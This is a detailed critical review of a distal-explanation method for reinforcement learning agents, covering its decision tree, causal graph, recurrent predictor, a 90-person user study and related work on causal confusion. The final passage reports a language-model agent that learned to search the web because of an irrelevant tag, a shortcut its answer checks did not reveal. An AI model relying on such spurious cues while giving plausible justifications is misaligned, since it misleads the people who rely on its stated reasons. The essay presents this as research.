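In the researchers' example, the agent has four fighting units and one barracks. The tree alone would give both facts as the reason for building a supply depot. The causal chain runs from supply depots to fighting units and then to destroyed units and buildings. Fighting units are the only variable in both the chain and the tests, so the final answer is that the agent has four fighting units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The preprint's text names barracks as the common variable, but barracks aren't on the chain, and the printed answer correctly gives fighting units.

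The example's numbers are also inconsistent with the published tree, which predicts "build barracks", not "build supply depot", when there are four fighting units and one barracks. Changing the number of barracks to three fixes this without changing the final answer.

The mismatch matters because the preprint describes two ways of finding the tests. The system can follow the current state down the tree or go straight to the leaf for the action the agent took. These give the same tests only when the tree predicts the agent's action correctly. When it doesn't, the state leads to the wrong leaf, and the right leaf has conditions the state doesn't meet. The definitions don't cover this case, which is common when the tree predicts an agent correctly only two-thirds of the time.

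The same procedure gives these results for all four actions:

| Action | Variables that the tree tests | Variables on the chain before the rewards | What the explanation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build barracks | Fighting units, barracks | Barracks, fighting units | Both |
| Build supply depot | Fighting units, barracks | Supply depots, fighting units | Fighting units |
| Train marine | Fighting units | Fighting units | Fighting units |
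| Attack | Fighting units | None | Nothing |

The explanation for an attack gives a goal but no reason, because the arrows from the attack lead directly to the rewards and the filter has nothing to keep as a reason.

The explanation for building a supply depot leaves out its most useful part, the number of barracks. When the agent has five or fewer fighting units, the tree's choice between a barracks and a supply depot depends only on that number. The filter removes it and keeps the number of fighting units, which would explain building a barracks equally well.

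Madumal and colleagues use the filter because the tree may test variables that are "not causally relevant to the action performed". But the graph shows what an action affects, and an agent can base its choice on something that its action doesn't affect. Suppose the coffee robot fetches an umbrella whenever it rains. A tree that imitates it would test for rain. The causal chain from fetching the umbrella leads to whether the robot gets wet, and rain isn't on it. The filter would therefore remove the obvious answer, "because it's raining".

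### Answering "why not?"

For a "why not?" question, the system looks for a small change to the state that would have led to a different action. The first version of the preprint sets this out as Algorithm 1:

1. Find the tree's tests for the action that the agent took.
2. For each test, move the threshold value slightly, so that it falls on the other side.
3. Put this new value into the current state and leave the other variables alone.
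4. Run the tree on the changed state, and collect the tests for the action that it now predicts.

The system then keeps the tested variables that are on the *foil's* causal chain, contrasts their actual and changed values, and adds the rewards.

Suppose the agent has three barracks and no more than five fighting units. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. The last test before the decision tree's leaf is whether the agent has more than two barracks. Algorithm 1 subtracts 0.01 from the threshold of 2 and sets the number of barracks in the state to 1.99. The tree now predicts "build barracks". Barracks are on the foil's chain, so the answer contrasts the actual 3 barracks with 1.99.

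No agent can have 1.99 barracks, but the tree treats exactly two barracks the same way, so the answer could instead be "The agent has three barracks, and it would build another if it had only two." This is a good contrastive explanation because it cites what differs between fact and foil, as Miller's difference condition requires, and shows the listener when the agent would behave differently. Since the filter now uses the foil's chain, the answer also includes the number of barracks, which the "why?" answer left out.

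(Taken literally, the definition would keep fighting units as well, since they are also in the tests and on the foil's chain. The example leaves them out, presumably because their value hasn't changed.)

Algorithm 1 changes one variable at a time, so it can't always find a change that leads to the foil. Suppose the agent has 22 fighting units and three barracks, and it attacks. The foil is "build barracks", which would require both no more than five fighting units and no more than two barracks. Algorithm 1 can lower the number of fighting units to 17.99, but the tree then predicts "train marine", or to 4.99, but the tree then predicts "build supply depot".

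The algorithm doesn't take the foil as an input or check whether the tree has reached it. The system could therefore answer "Why not build a barracks?" by contrasting 22 fighting units with 4.99, although at 4.99 the agent would build a supply depot. A simpler method would go to the "build barracks" leaf and list the conditions that the current state fails to meet. In this case, it would list both unmet conditions.

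### Predicting the distal action

So far, the explanation has given the agent's current situation and goal as reasons for its choice. The last part adds what the choice leads to. Krajna and colleagues call explanations that consider the anticipated future "proactive", and include both Melbourne systems in this group. The earlier system qualifies only because its chains end in future rewards, while the distal model's explanations also include a future action.

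Madumal and colleagues define a distal action as the one that depends the most on the agent taking its current action. A model-based agent could find such actions by looking up their preconditions. A model-free agent has no stored preconditions, so the researchers train a recurrent neural network to make an approximate prediction from past behaviour. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. This one is small, with a single hidden layer of 10 units. It computes

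$$\hat{y}_{t_{N+1}} = f(x_{t_1}, x_{t_2}, \ldots, x_{t_N};\ t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_N)$$

where each $x$ is the state and action at one moment and $\hat{y}$ contains the distal action and its expected cumulative reward. Only the action appears in the explanation.

The researchers cut the agent's history into training sequences that end in the last action of a causal chain, which in StarCraft is always an attack. The network learns to predict the "immediate next action" in the chain. They say that it trains on the same replay data as the tree, but that data contains only states and actions. The network must also have had the rewards to learn the expected reward.

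Repeated actions make the training target unclear. According to the tree, an agent with 6 to 18 fighting units trains marines. If each training action adds one marine and none die, the agent trains 13 times in a row before it attacks. After each of the first 12, the next action in the chain is to train another marine. The explanation for an agent with ten fighting units would then be that it trains a marine "to enable" training a marine. The researchers' example gives "attack" in this situation, which is much more helpful, so they may have skipped the repeats, although their definition doesn't mention doing so.

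The complete distal explanation for a "why not?" question has three parts:

$$(\vec{R} = \vec{r},\ \vec{X}_{con} = \vec{x}_{con},\ a_d) \quad \text{with } a_d \in A \cap A_c$$

The first two are the rewards and the contrasted variables, and $a_d$ is the predicted action. $A$ is the set of all the agent's actions, and $A_c$ is the set of actions on the current action's causal chain. If the network predicts an action outside $A_c$, the system omits it and gives the rest of the explanation. For a "why?" question, the variables from the "why?" procedure replace the contrasted ones.

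When the agent builds a supply depot, $A_c$ contains building a supply depot, training a marine and attacking. When it trains a marine, $A_c$ contains only training a marine and attacking. The rule doesn't exclude the current action, so training a marine would qualify as its own distal action.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares the old and new answers for an agent that trains a marine when someone asks "Why not build barracks?":

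| Part of the answer | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the action | It is more desirable to train a marine, to have more fighting units | It is more desirable to train a marine, because the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 fighting units |
| Later action | None | Training a marine enables an attack |
| Goal | Destroy more units and buildings | Destroy more units and buildings |

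The example shows the form of the sentences, but its numbers are inconsistent. The preprint gives 10 as the actual number of fighting units and 5 as the counterfactual number, yet the answer cites 18. In the tree, 5 is the boundary between building and training, and 18 is the boundary between training and attacking. "Fewer than 18" therefore explains why the agent didn't attack, and the sentence should have used 5 to explain why it didn't build a barracks. "Optimal" is also the wrong word for either number, since both only mark where the agent's behaviour tends to change.

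The comparison is also a little unfair to the causal explanation. The researchers generated the causal explanation with their definition for "why?" questions, so it contains no contrast, whereas the distal explanation comes from their definition for "why not?" questions. They could have used the earlier system's own contrastive definition here.

### When the next action doesn't depend on the current one

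By definition, a distal action depends on an earlier one, but the network learns to predict which action comes next. The next action often does depend on the earlier one. For example, an agent that builds its first barracks will probably train a marine soon afterwards, and couldn't have done so before. But an action can also regularly follow another without depending on it.

Suppose an agent has room for 20 more soldiers under its unit limit. In game after game, it builds another supply depot out of habit and then trains a marine. The network will learn to predict "train marine" after "build supply depot". The prediction passes the filter because training marines is on the supply depot's causal chain. The system will then explain that the agent built the depot so that it could train a marine, which is false, because it could have trained one without the depot.

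One way to measure dependence is to compare how likely the later action $b$ is when the agent takes the current action $a$ and when something prevents it:

$$P(b \mid do(a)) - P(b \mid do(\text{not } a))$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that we make the agent take the action, instead of waiting for cases in which it happens to. With made-up probabilities, the two cases look like this:

| Current action | Chance of training a marine next | Chance if something prevents the current action | Difference |
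|---|---|---|---|
| Build the first barracks | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Build an unneeded supply depot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The network's training target reflects only the first column of probabilities, where the two cases are identical. Using the word "enable" in an explanation requires the difference between the columns. Even that difference wouldn't always identify a single distal action. Without the first barracks, the agent can neither train marines nor attack with them, so both actions depend on it completely. Because the network is trained on the next action, it chooses the nearer one when there is such a tie.

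*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a related problem in models trained to imitate experts. A "copycat policy" predicts an expert's next action from the expert's previous actions alone. If consecutive actions are strongly correlated, this can work well even on new data, although the policy ignores the surroundings. One remedy listed in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) is to hide the past positions in half of the training examples so that the model has to use other information. Madumal's network also receives past actions as input, so it could learn the agent's routine without learning what makes each step possible. Hiding some of the history might make it rely more on the state, but it would still be learning to predict the next action.

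A program can learn preconditions directly. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020), an agent learned which subtasks become available after others are complete. After 20 episodes in StarCraft II, it had inferred the game's 163 preconditions with more than 94% precision and 96% recall. It also learned that some buildings, such as the engineering bay, are unnecessary for training units, and stopped building them. The supply depot case requires this distinction between necessary and unnecessary buildings. A system with these preconditions could check whether the current action had made the later one possible before it used the word "enable".

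The causal graph can also exclude a later action that depends on the current one. In StarCraft II, a player needs a supply depot before building a barracks. The graph has no arrow from supply depots to barracks, so "build barracks" isn't on the supply depot's chain. Even if the network correctly predicts that the agent will build a barracks next, the system must leave it out of the explanation. Hand-drawn graphs often omit real dependencies, and the researchers' graph omits this one even though the game's rules are well known.

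### Prediction accuracy in six tasks

Madumal and colleagues gave the tree the same task prediction test as the earlier equations, on the same six tasks. For each task, the table compares the tree with the best of the three kinds of regression. It also includes an unlimited tree, which grows until every leaf contains examples of only one action.

| Task | Best equations | Limited tree | Unlimited tree |
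|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

The limited tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the equations in every task, by between 0.7 percentage points in LunarLander and 19 in MountainCar. We should expect this, because the tree learns from pairs of states and actions, and the test measures how well it predicts the action in a given state. The equations learn to predict quantities such as the number of barracks, so the earlier system needs an extra rule to get an action from them. That rule assumes the agent will act on whichever variable is furthest from its predicted value, and it wasn't trained on the agent's choices. The tree's higher accuracy is a good reason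 to use it for predicting actions, but it isn't evidence that explanations drawn from the tree are closer to the agent's own reasons.

The StarCraft comparison may also involve two different agents. The preprint reports the same scores for the equations as the AAAI paper, but it labels the agent A3C, while the AAAI paper lists A2C, a related algorithm. Unless one label is a mistake, the researchers compared a tree for one agent with equations for another.

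Limiting the tree's size did little harm. The unlimited tree was better in four tasks, but never by more than about four percentage points, and in StarCraft it was 11 points worse. It probably overfitted the training data. The replay data include the agent's early trial and error, and a tree that grows until it has no errors will copy those actions too. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* also reports that a larger model did worse. A tree with 199 nodes matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of states, while a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched it in 63.3%. This was likely because the training labels were inconsistent, since the researchers had sampled them from the agent's action probabilities.

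BipedalWalker, which has continuous actions, is again the hardest task. A tree with four leaves can predict only four different outputs. The preprint doesn't define a correct prediction for this task, so the 68.0% is difficult to compare with the other scores.

All of these figures are for the tree. The researchers present them as the accuracy of the distal explanation model, but they give none for the recurrent network, which predicts the distal action. So the 97.4% doesn't show how often an attack follows when the system explains that training a marine will enable one.

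## Whether distal explanations help people understand an agent

The decision tree imitates the agent accurately, but that doesn't show that people learn anything from explanations based on it. Madumal and colleagues tested whether people do, using 90 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched agents in three scenarios and received no explanation, causal explanations from the older system or distal explanations from the new one.

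### Three scenarios and three conditions

All three scenarios use StarCraft II's units and graphics, but two of them are new tasks:

- **Adversarial.** This is the simplified game from the 120-person study.
- **Rescue.** The agent uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it back to base, with an armed unit to help against enemies. It has five actions.
- **Collaborative.** A fissure divides the map between the agent, which has five actions, and the participant, who has four. Together they have to build a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

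Each person saw all three scenarios and all three conditions, in random order. One group had no explanation in the adversarial scenario, causal explanations in the rescue and distal explanations in the collaborative task. The other two groups had different combinations, so 30 people saw each pairing of scenario and condition. Comparing conditions within a scenario therefore means comparing different people.

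In each scenario, participants first learned to recognise the available actions. They then watched four clips of about 10 seconds each and could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. They rated the explanation after each clip. Finally, they watched four new clips and made a prediction for each, choosing from three actions or "I don't know".

Participants rated their experience with StarCraft II at only 1.47 out of 5 on average, and this experience did not significantly correlate with their scores. The researchers excluded another 16 people who rushed or gave meaningless reasons for their predictions. They also paid a 50-cent bonus for each correct prediction above 10, which was probably a weak incentive, since participants averaged about seven correct out of 12.

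### How well people predicted

The table shows the share of correct predictions. The last two columns compare distal with causal explanations, the first using a test on all the predictions and the second using a test on participants' individual scores.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | p (predictions) | p (participants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0.325 |
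| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

(One row of the preprint gives the causal score in the adversarial scenario as 0.50. The test statistic in the same row fits 0.53, which is also the figure elsewhere in that table.)

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios by both tests. They did significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the difference was 31 percentage points.

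The causal explanations did surprisingly badly in that scenario. People who had them got 61 of 120 predictions right, compared with 56 for people who had no explanation. Causal explanations had their clearest advantage over no explanation in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.019), although it fell just short of significance in the participant-level test (p = 0.056). This roughly agrees with Madumal and colleagues' 120-person study, in which causal explanations helped people predict an agent in the same game. The new results give little reason to think the benefit extends to other tasks.

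Distal explanations also did better than causal ones in the other two scenarios, by 7 and 9 points, but the study was too small to measure differences of this size reliably. Even if we treat every prediction as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the adversarial scenario runs from about 6 points in favour of causal explanations to 19 in favour of distal ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, the researchers would have needed about 860 independent predictions in each condition, or more than 200 people making four predictions each, instead of 30 people. These two results are therefore inconclusive, and they don't show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well.

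### Four predictions from each person

Each person made four predictions in a scenario, so the predictions weren't independent. Someone who misunderstood the scenario would probably have got several wrong. The tests on proportions treat the 120 predictions in each condition as if they came from 120 people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

The mistake matters most if each participant gets either all four predictions right or all four wrong. The 120 predictions would then carry only as much information as 30, and the test statistic would be a quarter of its size. The main result, the difference between distal and causal explanations in the collaborative scenario, would still be significant, with the statistic falling from 25.5 to 6.4 (p ≈ 0.01).

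The second version of the preprint adds the participant-level tests, which avoid the problem by using one score per person. A small flaw is that their p-values match those of a paired test, which is meant for two scores from the same person, even though the scores being compared came from different people. An unpaired test would have been appropriate, but it would probably not change the collaborative result, where the t-statistic is about 4.4.

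### Why the collaborative scenario stands out

Distal explanations helped much more in the collaborative scenario than in the others, and the researchers leave open why. They say the collaborative scenario was much harder, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference. Without explanations, people did worse in the adversarial scenario (0.38) than in the collaborative one (0.46), and 0.38 is barely above the one-third expected from guessing randomly among the actions.

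A more likely reason is that participants answered a different question. In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, they said what the agent would do next. In the collaborative scenario, they were asked "What would you do next?", and the right answer was the action that best supported the agent. A high score therefore shows that someone knew how to help the agent, which is related to understanding it but not the same.

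Naming a future action could help a participant work out what the agent needs. Suppose the participant reads that the agent built a factory because this enables it to build a laboratory. If the laboratory needs fuel that only the participant can deliver, they can work out that they should deliver it. From a causal explanation, they would learn that the agent built the factory to have more factories and eventually an elite unit, but not what it needs now.

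Prior knowledge may also have affected the results. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used common sense, particularly in the rescue and adversarial scenarios. Most people can guess that an army will attack or that a rescue aircraft will return to base, so hearing about the later action may add little. They can't guess an invented building order in the same way. On this view, distal explanations should help whenever the sequence of steps is unfamiliar, whether or not the person has to take part. The study can't separate the two possibilities because the only scenario with an unfamiliar sequence was also the only one with the different question.

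The result still matters despite the difference in questions, because people often need to work with an agent and benefit from explanations that help them do so. But it is evidence about coordination, and in the two scenarios that tested how well people could predict the agent itself, distal explanations had no significant advantage over causal ones.

Task prediction also suits distal explanations particularly well. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers using a next-action test can't include the agent's next action in the explanation, because that would give away the answer. Madumal's group tested people on new clips, so the explanations they had read didn't directly reveal the answers. But someone who has read several times that training marines enables an attack has learned which action tends to come next, which is what participants are asked to predict.

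### Separating the future action from the other changes

Even in the collaborative scenario, the study can't show that the future action made the difference, because the distal and causal conditions differed in at least three ways:

- the distal explanation named a later action;
- the two systems could pick different variables as reasons;
- the distal explanation could include a number from the tree, such as the 18 fighting units in the preprint's example, where the causal explanation only said "more".

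The number could matter a great deal, because a participant who remembers "18" can predict when the agent will switch from training to attacking, even without knowing that training enables attacking.

An ablation, which is an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, could separate these effects. The simplest version would have four conditions:

| Source of the reasons | Without a later action | With a later action |
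|---|---|---|
| Old equations | The existing causal explanation | Causal explanation plus "to enable an attack" |
| Decision tree | Distal explanation with the later action removed | The existing distal explanation |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of the later action, and comparing the two rows would show the effect of the tree. The table would also show whether the later action helped only alongside the tree's numbers. The researchers would need to use the same sentence template throughout and ask participants in the collaborative scenario both what the agent will do next and what they themselves would do.

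Two more conditions would be worth adding. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a study could use a plain description of the agent's next action, without reasons, as its baseline. Here, the baseline could be "The agent will train a marine and later attack." If people did as well with that sentence as with a full distal explanation, the benefit would come from the forecast rather than from knowing that one action makes the other possible.

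The other condition would control for the amount of text, because the distal explanation in the preprint's example is longer than the causal one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no new information, for a similar purpose. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits, then took a test without help. Those who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones (p = 0.0025), and the placebic explanations were no better than none.

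### What the ratings add

Participants also rated each explanation on the same four qualities as in the 120-person study, using Hoffman and colleagues' five-point scale. Madumal's group compared the share of ratings that were a 5. Each pair in the table gives the number for distal explanations first, then the number for causal ones, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Quality | Adversarial | Rescue | Collaborative |
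|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.56, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.20* |
| Sufficient detail | 0.56, 0.40* | 0.35, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.18* |
| Satisfying | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.29, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.23* |
| Understanding | 0.46, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.19* |

Distal explanations did significantly better on all four qualities in the collaborative scenario, only on sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario, and on none in the rescue scenario. The adversarial result (p = 0.014) is weak because it is one of 12 comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

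Madumal and colleagues write that the ratings "mirror" the predictions. This is true of the collaborative scenario but less so of the rescue, where people given distal explanations made slightly better predictions but gave slightly fewer top ratings on three of the four qualities.

The collaborative ratings are also weaker evidence than the predictions. Again, 30 people supplied 120 ratings in each condition, and people who like one explanation probably tend to like the next. In the worst case, where each person gives the same rating every time, the differences for "complete" and "satisfying" would not be significant, and the other two would be borderline. The preprint has no participant-level test for the ratings.

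The four qualities should also not be counted as four separate successes, because participants may have given the same general impression four times. In the collaborative scenario, the share of top ratings is between 0.40 and 0.42 on every quality for distal explanations, and between 0.18 and 0.23 for causal explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found this pattern in a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, where ratings of satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of about 0.99. The paper attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every answer.

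People can misjudge how useful an explanation is. In Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, they found the placebic explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. *ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap between ratings and usefulness for reinforcement learning. Its explanations show which past action an agent could have changed to avoid a failure, such as a crash. Participants rated them higher on every quality than a version that left out the alternative action, but the explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct failures.

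Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined five items adapted from the Hoffman scale. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify graphs, using highlighting that was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Ratings on the five items correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of people's predictions (0.24 at most). When the highlighting was 55% correct, participants predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

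Baer and colleagues say that the scale lacks psychometric validation, whereas *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) says that experts assessed the same scale's content and that pilot studies tested whether it measures a distinct quality. Both could be right if the pilot studies were too limited to count as full validation. Either way, the ratings show what people thought of the distal explanations, and the prediction scores are better evidence of what they learned.

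At the end of the experiment, Madumal's group also showed participants causal and distal explanations side by side for three more clips, and participants moved a slider to show which they preferred. This would have been the best evidence about preference, because each person judged both explanations for the same behaviour. The results section of the preprint's first version doesn't include the results of this comparison.

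### Correct predictions without understanding

Prediction scores also have limits, because people can predict well for the wrong reasons. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting got at least 80% of their predictions right. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of them described it correctly, nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, but others probably relied on something that happened to correlate with it.

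*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found fewer such cases in a larger group. Of its 1,250 participants, 8% correctly predicted an algorithm's behaviour at least 80% of the time with a mental model that had little or nothing in common with what the algorithm was doing. People whose mental model matched completely were right 97.5% of the time. Someone who understands an algorithm correctly is therefore very likely to predict it well, but accurate predictions are a much less reliable sign of understanding.

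Madumal's group required participants to write a reason for each prediction, and used these reasons to exclude people who had not taken the task seriously. They could also have coded the reasons, as they did with the 240 explanations in their earlier study, to check whether people in the distal condition more often mentioned that one action makes another possible. If so, and if the people who mentioned this also predicted better, that would be much stronger evidence that the distal explanations worked as intended.

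### Replications and related tests

No independent replication of the 90-person study seems to have appeared. A survey by Stephanie Milani and colleagues, cited in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran a user study of their successor to the action influence model in a simpler strategy game, but they describe it as an exploratory, qualitative study with experts, so it doesn't test Madumal's result.

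*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) makes the closest related comparison. Its 120 participants, 15 in each condition, played games with advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. Some received explanations naming the subgoal behind a recommended action, and others received explanations tracing a chain of causal links. Both kinds helped people recognise good advice. When the advice was poor, people with causal-chain explanations produced the least efficient plans of any group that received explanations, in both games. This fits the idea that a nearby future step is more useful for deciding what to do than a chain of causes, though groups of 15 are small.

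The 2025 goal-identification study with Pacman agents gives some further support for explanations about the future. Participants chose among four possible goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
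| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that look further ahead did best, but the comparison has the same kind of problem as Madumal's because the explanations also differ in form. People may learn more from a video than from a sentence. Most of the reward forecast's advantage came from one goal, losing a life as quickly as possible. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign.

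Researchers still use action prediction, but not always to test the same thing. In *ReShap* (2026), participants get a simplified policy for an Atari game and work out which action it would produce. This tests whether they can read the policy, whereas Madumal's participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips. Other researchers ask participants about failures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) divided 70 people into groups with and without explanations and asked them to identify what in the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unwanted.

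None of these tests measures whether people understand the relationship that a distal explanation is supposed to convey. Gyevnar and Towers describe a test that comes closer, in which people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For distal explanations, researchers could ask whether the agent would still be able to attack if it had not trained any marines, or to train marines if it had not built another supply depot. Someone who has only learned the usual order of the agent's actions might answer "no" to both. Someone who understands which actions enable others would know that the second answer depends on whether the agent still has room for more units.

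## Whether the explanation gives the agent's own reasons

People can predict an agent's actions correctly and be wrong about its reasons, so an explanation that helps them predict may still give the wrong reasons. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification shows why a decision is good, but it doesn't have to describe how the agent reached it. Suppose a chess player moves a rook out of habit, and the move happens to prevent checkmate. "It prevents checkmate" justifies the move but doesn't explain why the player made it.

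Someone learning to play StarCraft II wants to know which moves are good, but someone deciding whether to rely on an agent in a new situation needs to know how it chooses. An agent that makes a good choice for a bad reason can choose badly when the situation changes.

### What each part of the two systems represents

The older causal system mostly gives justifications. If an agent picked its actions by rolling a die, the system would explain why it trained a marine in the same way as it would for a skilled agent, because it answers "why?" questions using only the graph and the current state of the game. The true answer would be that the die landed on that action.

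A justification can also be an explanation if the agent chooses actions because they are good. Madumal and colleagues assume something close to this when they use the equations to predict actions, reasoning that the agent will try to follow the optimal policy. This assumption is reasonable for a well-trained agent in familiar situations, but it is weakest for an agent that is badly trained or in an unfamiliar situation, which is when people most need an explanation.

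The graph shows what the researchers know about the game, because a person drew its arrows. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes the causal relationships in the graph as part of the "agent's knowledge about the world", but it also says that a model-free agent doesn't explicitly learn how its world works.

The decision tree is a real improvement because it depends on what the agent does. No tree could predict the die-rolling agent better than chance, and the low accuracy would warn researchers not to use it. The table applies the same kind of test to all the parts:

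| Part | What it represents | Would it change if the agent acted differently? | Would it change if the agent took the same actions for different reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | Effects of actions on the game | Somewhat, because the data come from the agent's own games | No |
| Causal graph | The researchers' view of the game | No | No |
| Decision tree | The agent's action in each state | Yes | No |
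| Recurrent network | The action that tends to come next | Yes | No |

The answer in the last column is always "no" because neither system uses the agent's internal workings. The preprint presents task prediction as a measure of how faithful the tree is to the agent's policy. It is one if "faithful" means producing the same actions, but two policies can produce the same actions throughout training while relying on different features.

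Sometimes the tree doesn't even choose the same action as the agent. In BipedalWalker, it matched the agent's action 68% of the time, so its tests can't account for the remaining third or so. At most roughly 68% of the explanations are correct, since the tree can also reach the right action for the wrong reason. If the errors were independent, the tree would match ten actions in a row only about 2% of the time.

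The errors may also be concentrated in the actions that people ask about. Miller reports that people tend to ask about events they find surprising, and a small tree could easily get those events wrong. Suppose the StarCraft tree gets 3 actions out of 100 wrong, and a viewer asks about the six most surprising actions, which include those three. Half of the answers the viewer receives would then be based on a wrong prediction of the agent's action, even though the tree is 97% accurate.

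### When the filter removes the real reason

A different problem arises when the tree copies the agent accurately but the agent relies on the wrong feature. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) studies this problem as "causal confusion", where an agent has learned to rely on a correlation that doesn't hold in every situation.

In one example, an agent drives a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, picking up a passenger and taking them to a destination. The agent's inputs are the taxi's position, the passenger's location, the destination and a description of the passenger. The description strongly predicts the destination, so an agent could ignore the destination, use the description instead and do well until a passenger wants to go somewhere the description doesn't predict.

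Suppose we use Madumal's method to explain such an agent. Assume that passengers are students or tourists, that students nearly always go to the north stop, and that the agent has learned to drive north when a student is on board.

1. The tree copies this behaviour. On the way to the "go north" leaf, it tests whether the passenger is a student and which row the taxi is in.
2. In the causal graph, going north changes the taxi's position, which affects whether the passenger arrives. The description isn't on this chain, because driving north doesn't change who the passenger is.
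3. The filter keeps the position and removes the description.
4. The system answers that the taxi went north because it was in row 2 and its goal is to deliver the passenger.

The answer sounds sensible, but it leaves out the fact that made the agent go north instead of south. If a student wants to go to the south stop, the agent will still drive north, and the explanation will be the same.

An agent that correctly used the destination would get the same explanation, because driving doesn't change the destination and the filter would remove it too. A reader therefore couldn't tell the good agent from the confused one. Without the filter, the confused agent's explanation would include "the passenger is a student" and the good agent's would include "the destination is the north stop".

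The filter removes irrelevant variables that a tree can pick up by accident, which makes explanations shorter. But an irrelevant variable may also be in the tree because the agent really uses it, and the causal graph can't show which. It would be safer to report such variables separately, for example by adding "The agent's choice also seems to depend on the passenger's description, which shouldn't matter."

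*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CausalPPO, a method that removes irrelevant features from the input to the agent's policy, so the agent can't learn to use them. Someone still has to know which features are irrelevant, as with Madumal's graph. But Madumal's filter removes them only from the explanation, so the agent can still use them.

Even an unfiltered tree might not reveal the problem. If every student in the training data went north, the description and the destination would predict the agent's actions equally well, and the tree-learning program could choose either. The tree might then test the destination even though the agent uses the description. Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers first discovered causal confusion in imitation learning. Training a tree to copy an agent is a form of imitation learning, so causal confusion can arise in the tree as well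 as in the agent.

### Detecting causal confusion

To find out which of two correlated features an agent uses, researchers have to change one without changing the other. Gajcin and Dusparic's method does this in "critical" states, where the agent is usually about to finish part of its task. The change creates an unusual situation, such as a student who wants to go south, and the method then lets the agent continue for a few steps.

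If the agent does badly, the change may have made the task impossible. To check this, the method also trains policies that can use only some of the features. If one of these does much better than the agent in the changed situation, the task was possible, and the method flags the state.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a taxi agent they had deliberately confused by scrambling the destination during training. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged none of the pickups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. When they trained a new agent to use the destination after each pickup, the method flagged nothing.

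The researchers describe this small demonstration as exploratory. They knew what the confusion was because they had created it, they did some of the steps by hand, and they tried only four of the 32 possible combinations of five features. But the method provides evidence from changing a feature and observing the agent itself, which Madumal's systems don't provide.

Agents can also rely on a misleading cue when nobody has scrambled their inputs. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives the example of Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can play by watching the paddle. If the opponent starts to move differently, such an agent will miss the ball.

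Language-model agents have the same problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent to answer factual questions, which usually need a web search, and maths problems, which usually need a Python program. They marked the factual questions with an irrelevant tag that looked like a web reference. When they later put the tag on simple maths problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

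The agent's accuracy on those problems was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking its answers would not have revealed the tag's effect on searching. Someone who asked why the agent had searched might accept "to find information that helps with the answer". That would be a justification, and a poor one for a maths problem, but the tag caused most of the searches.

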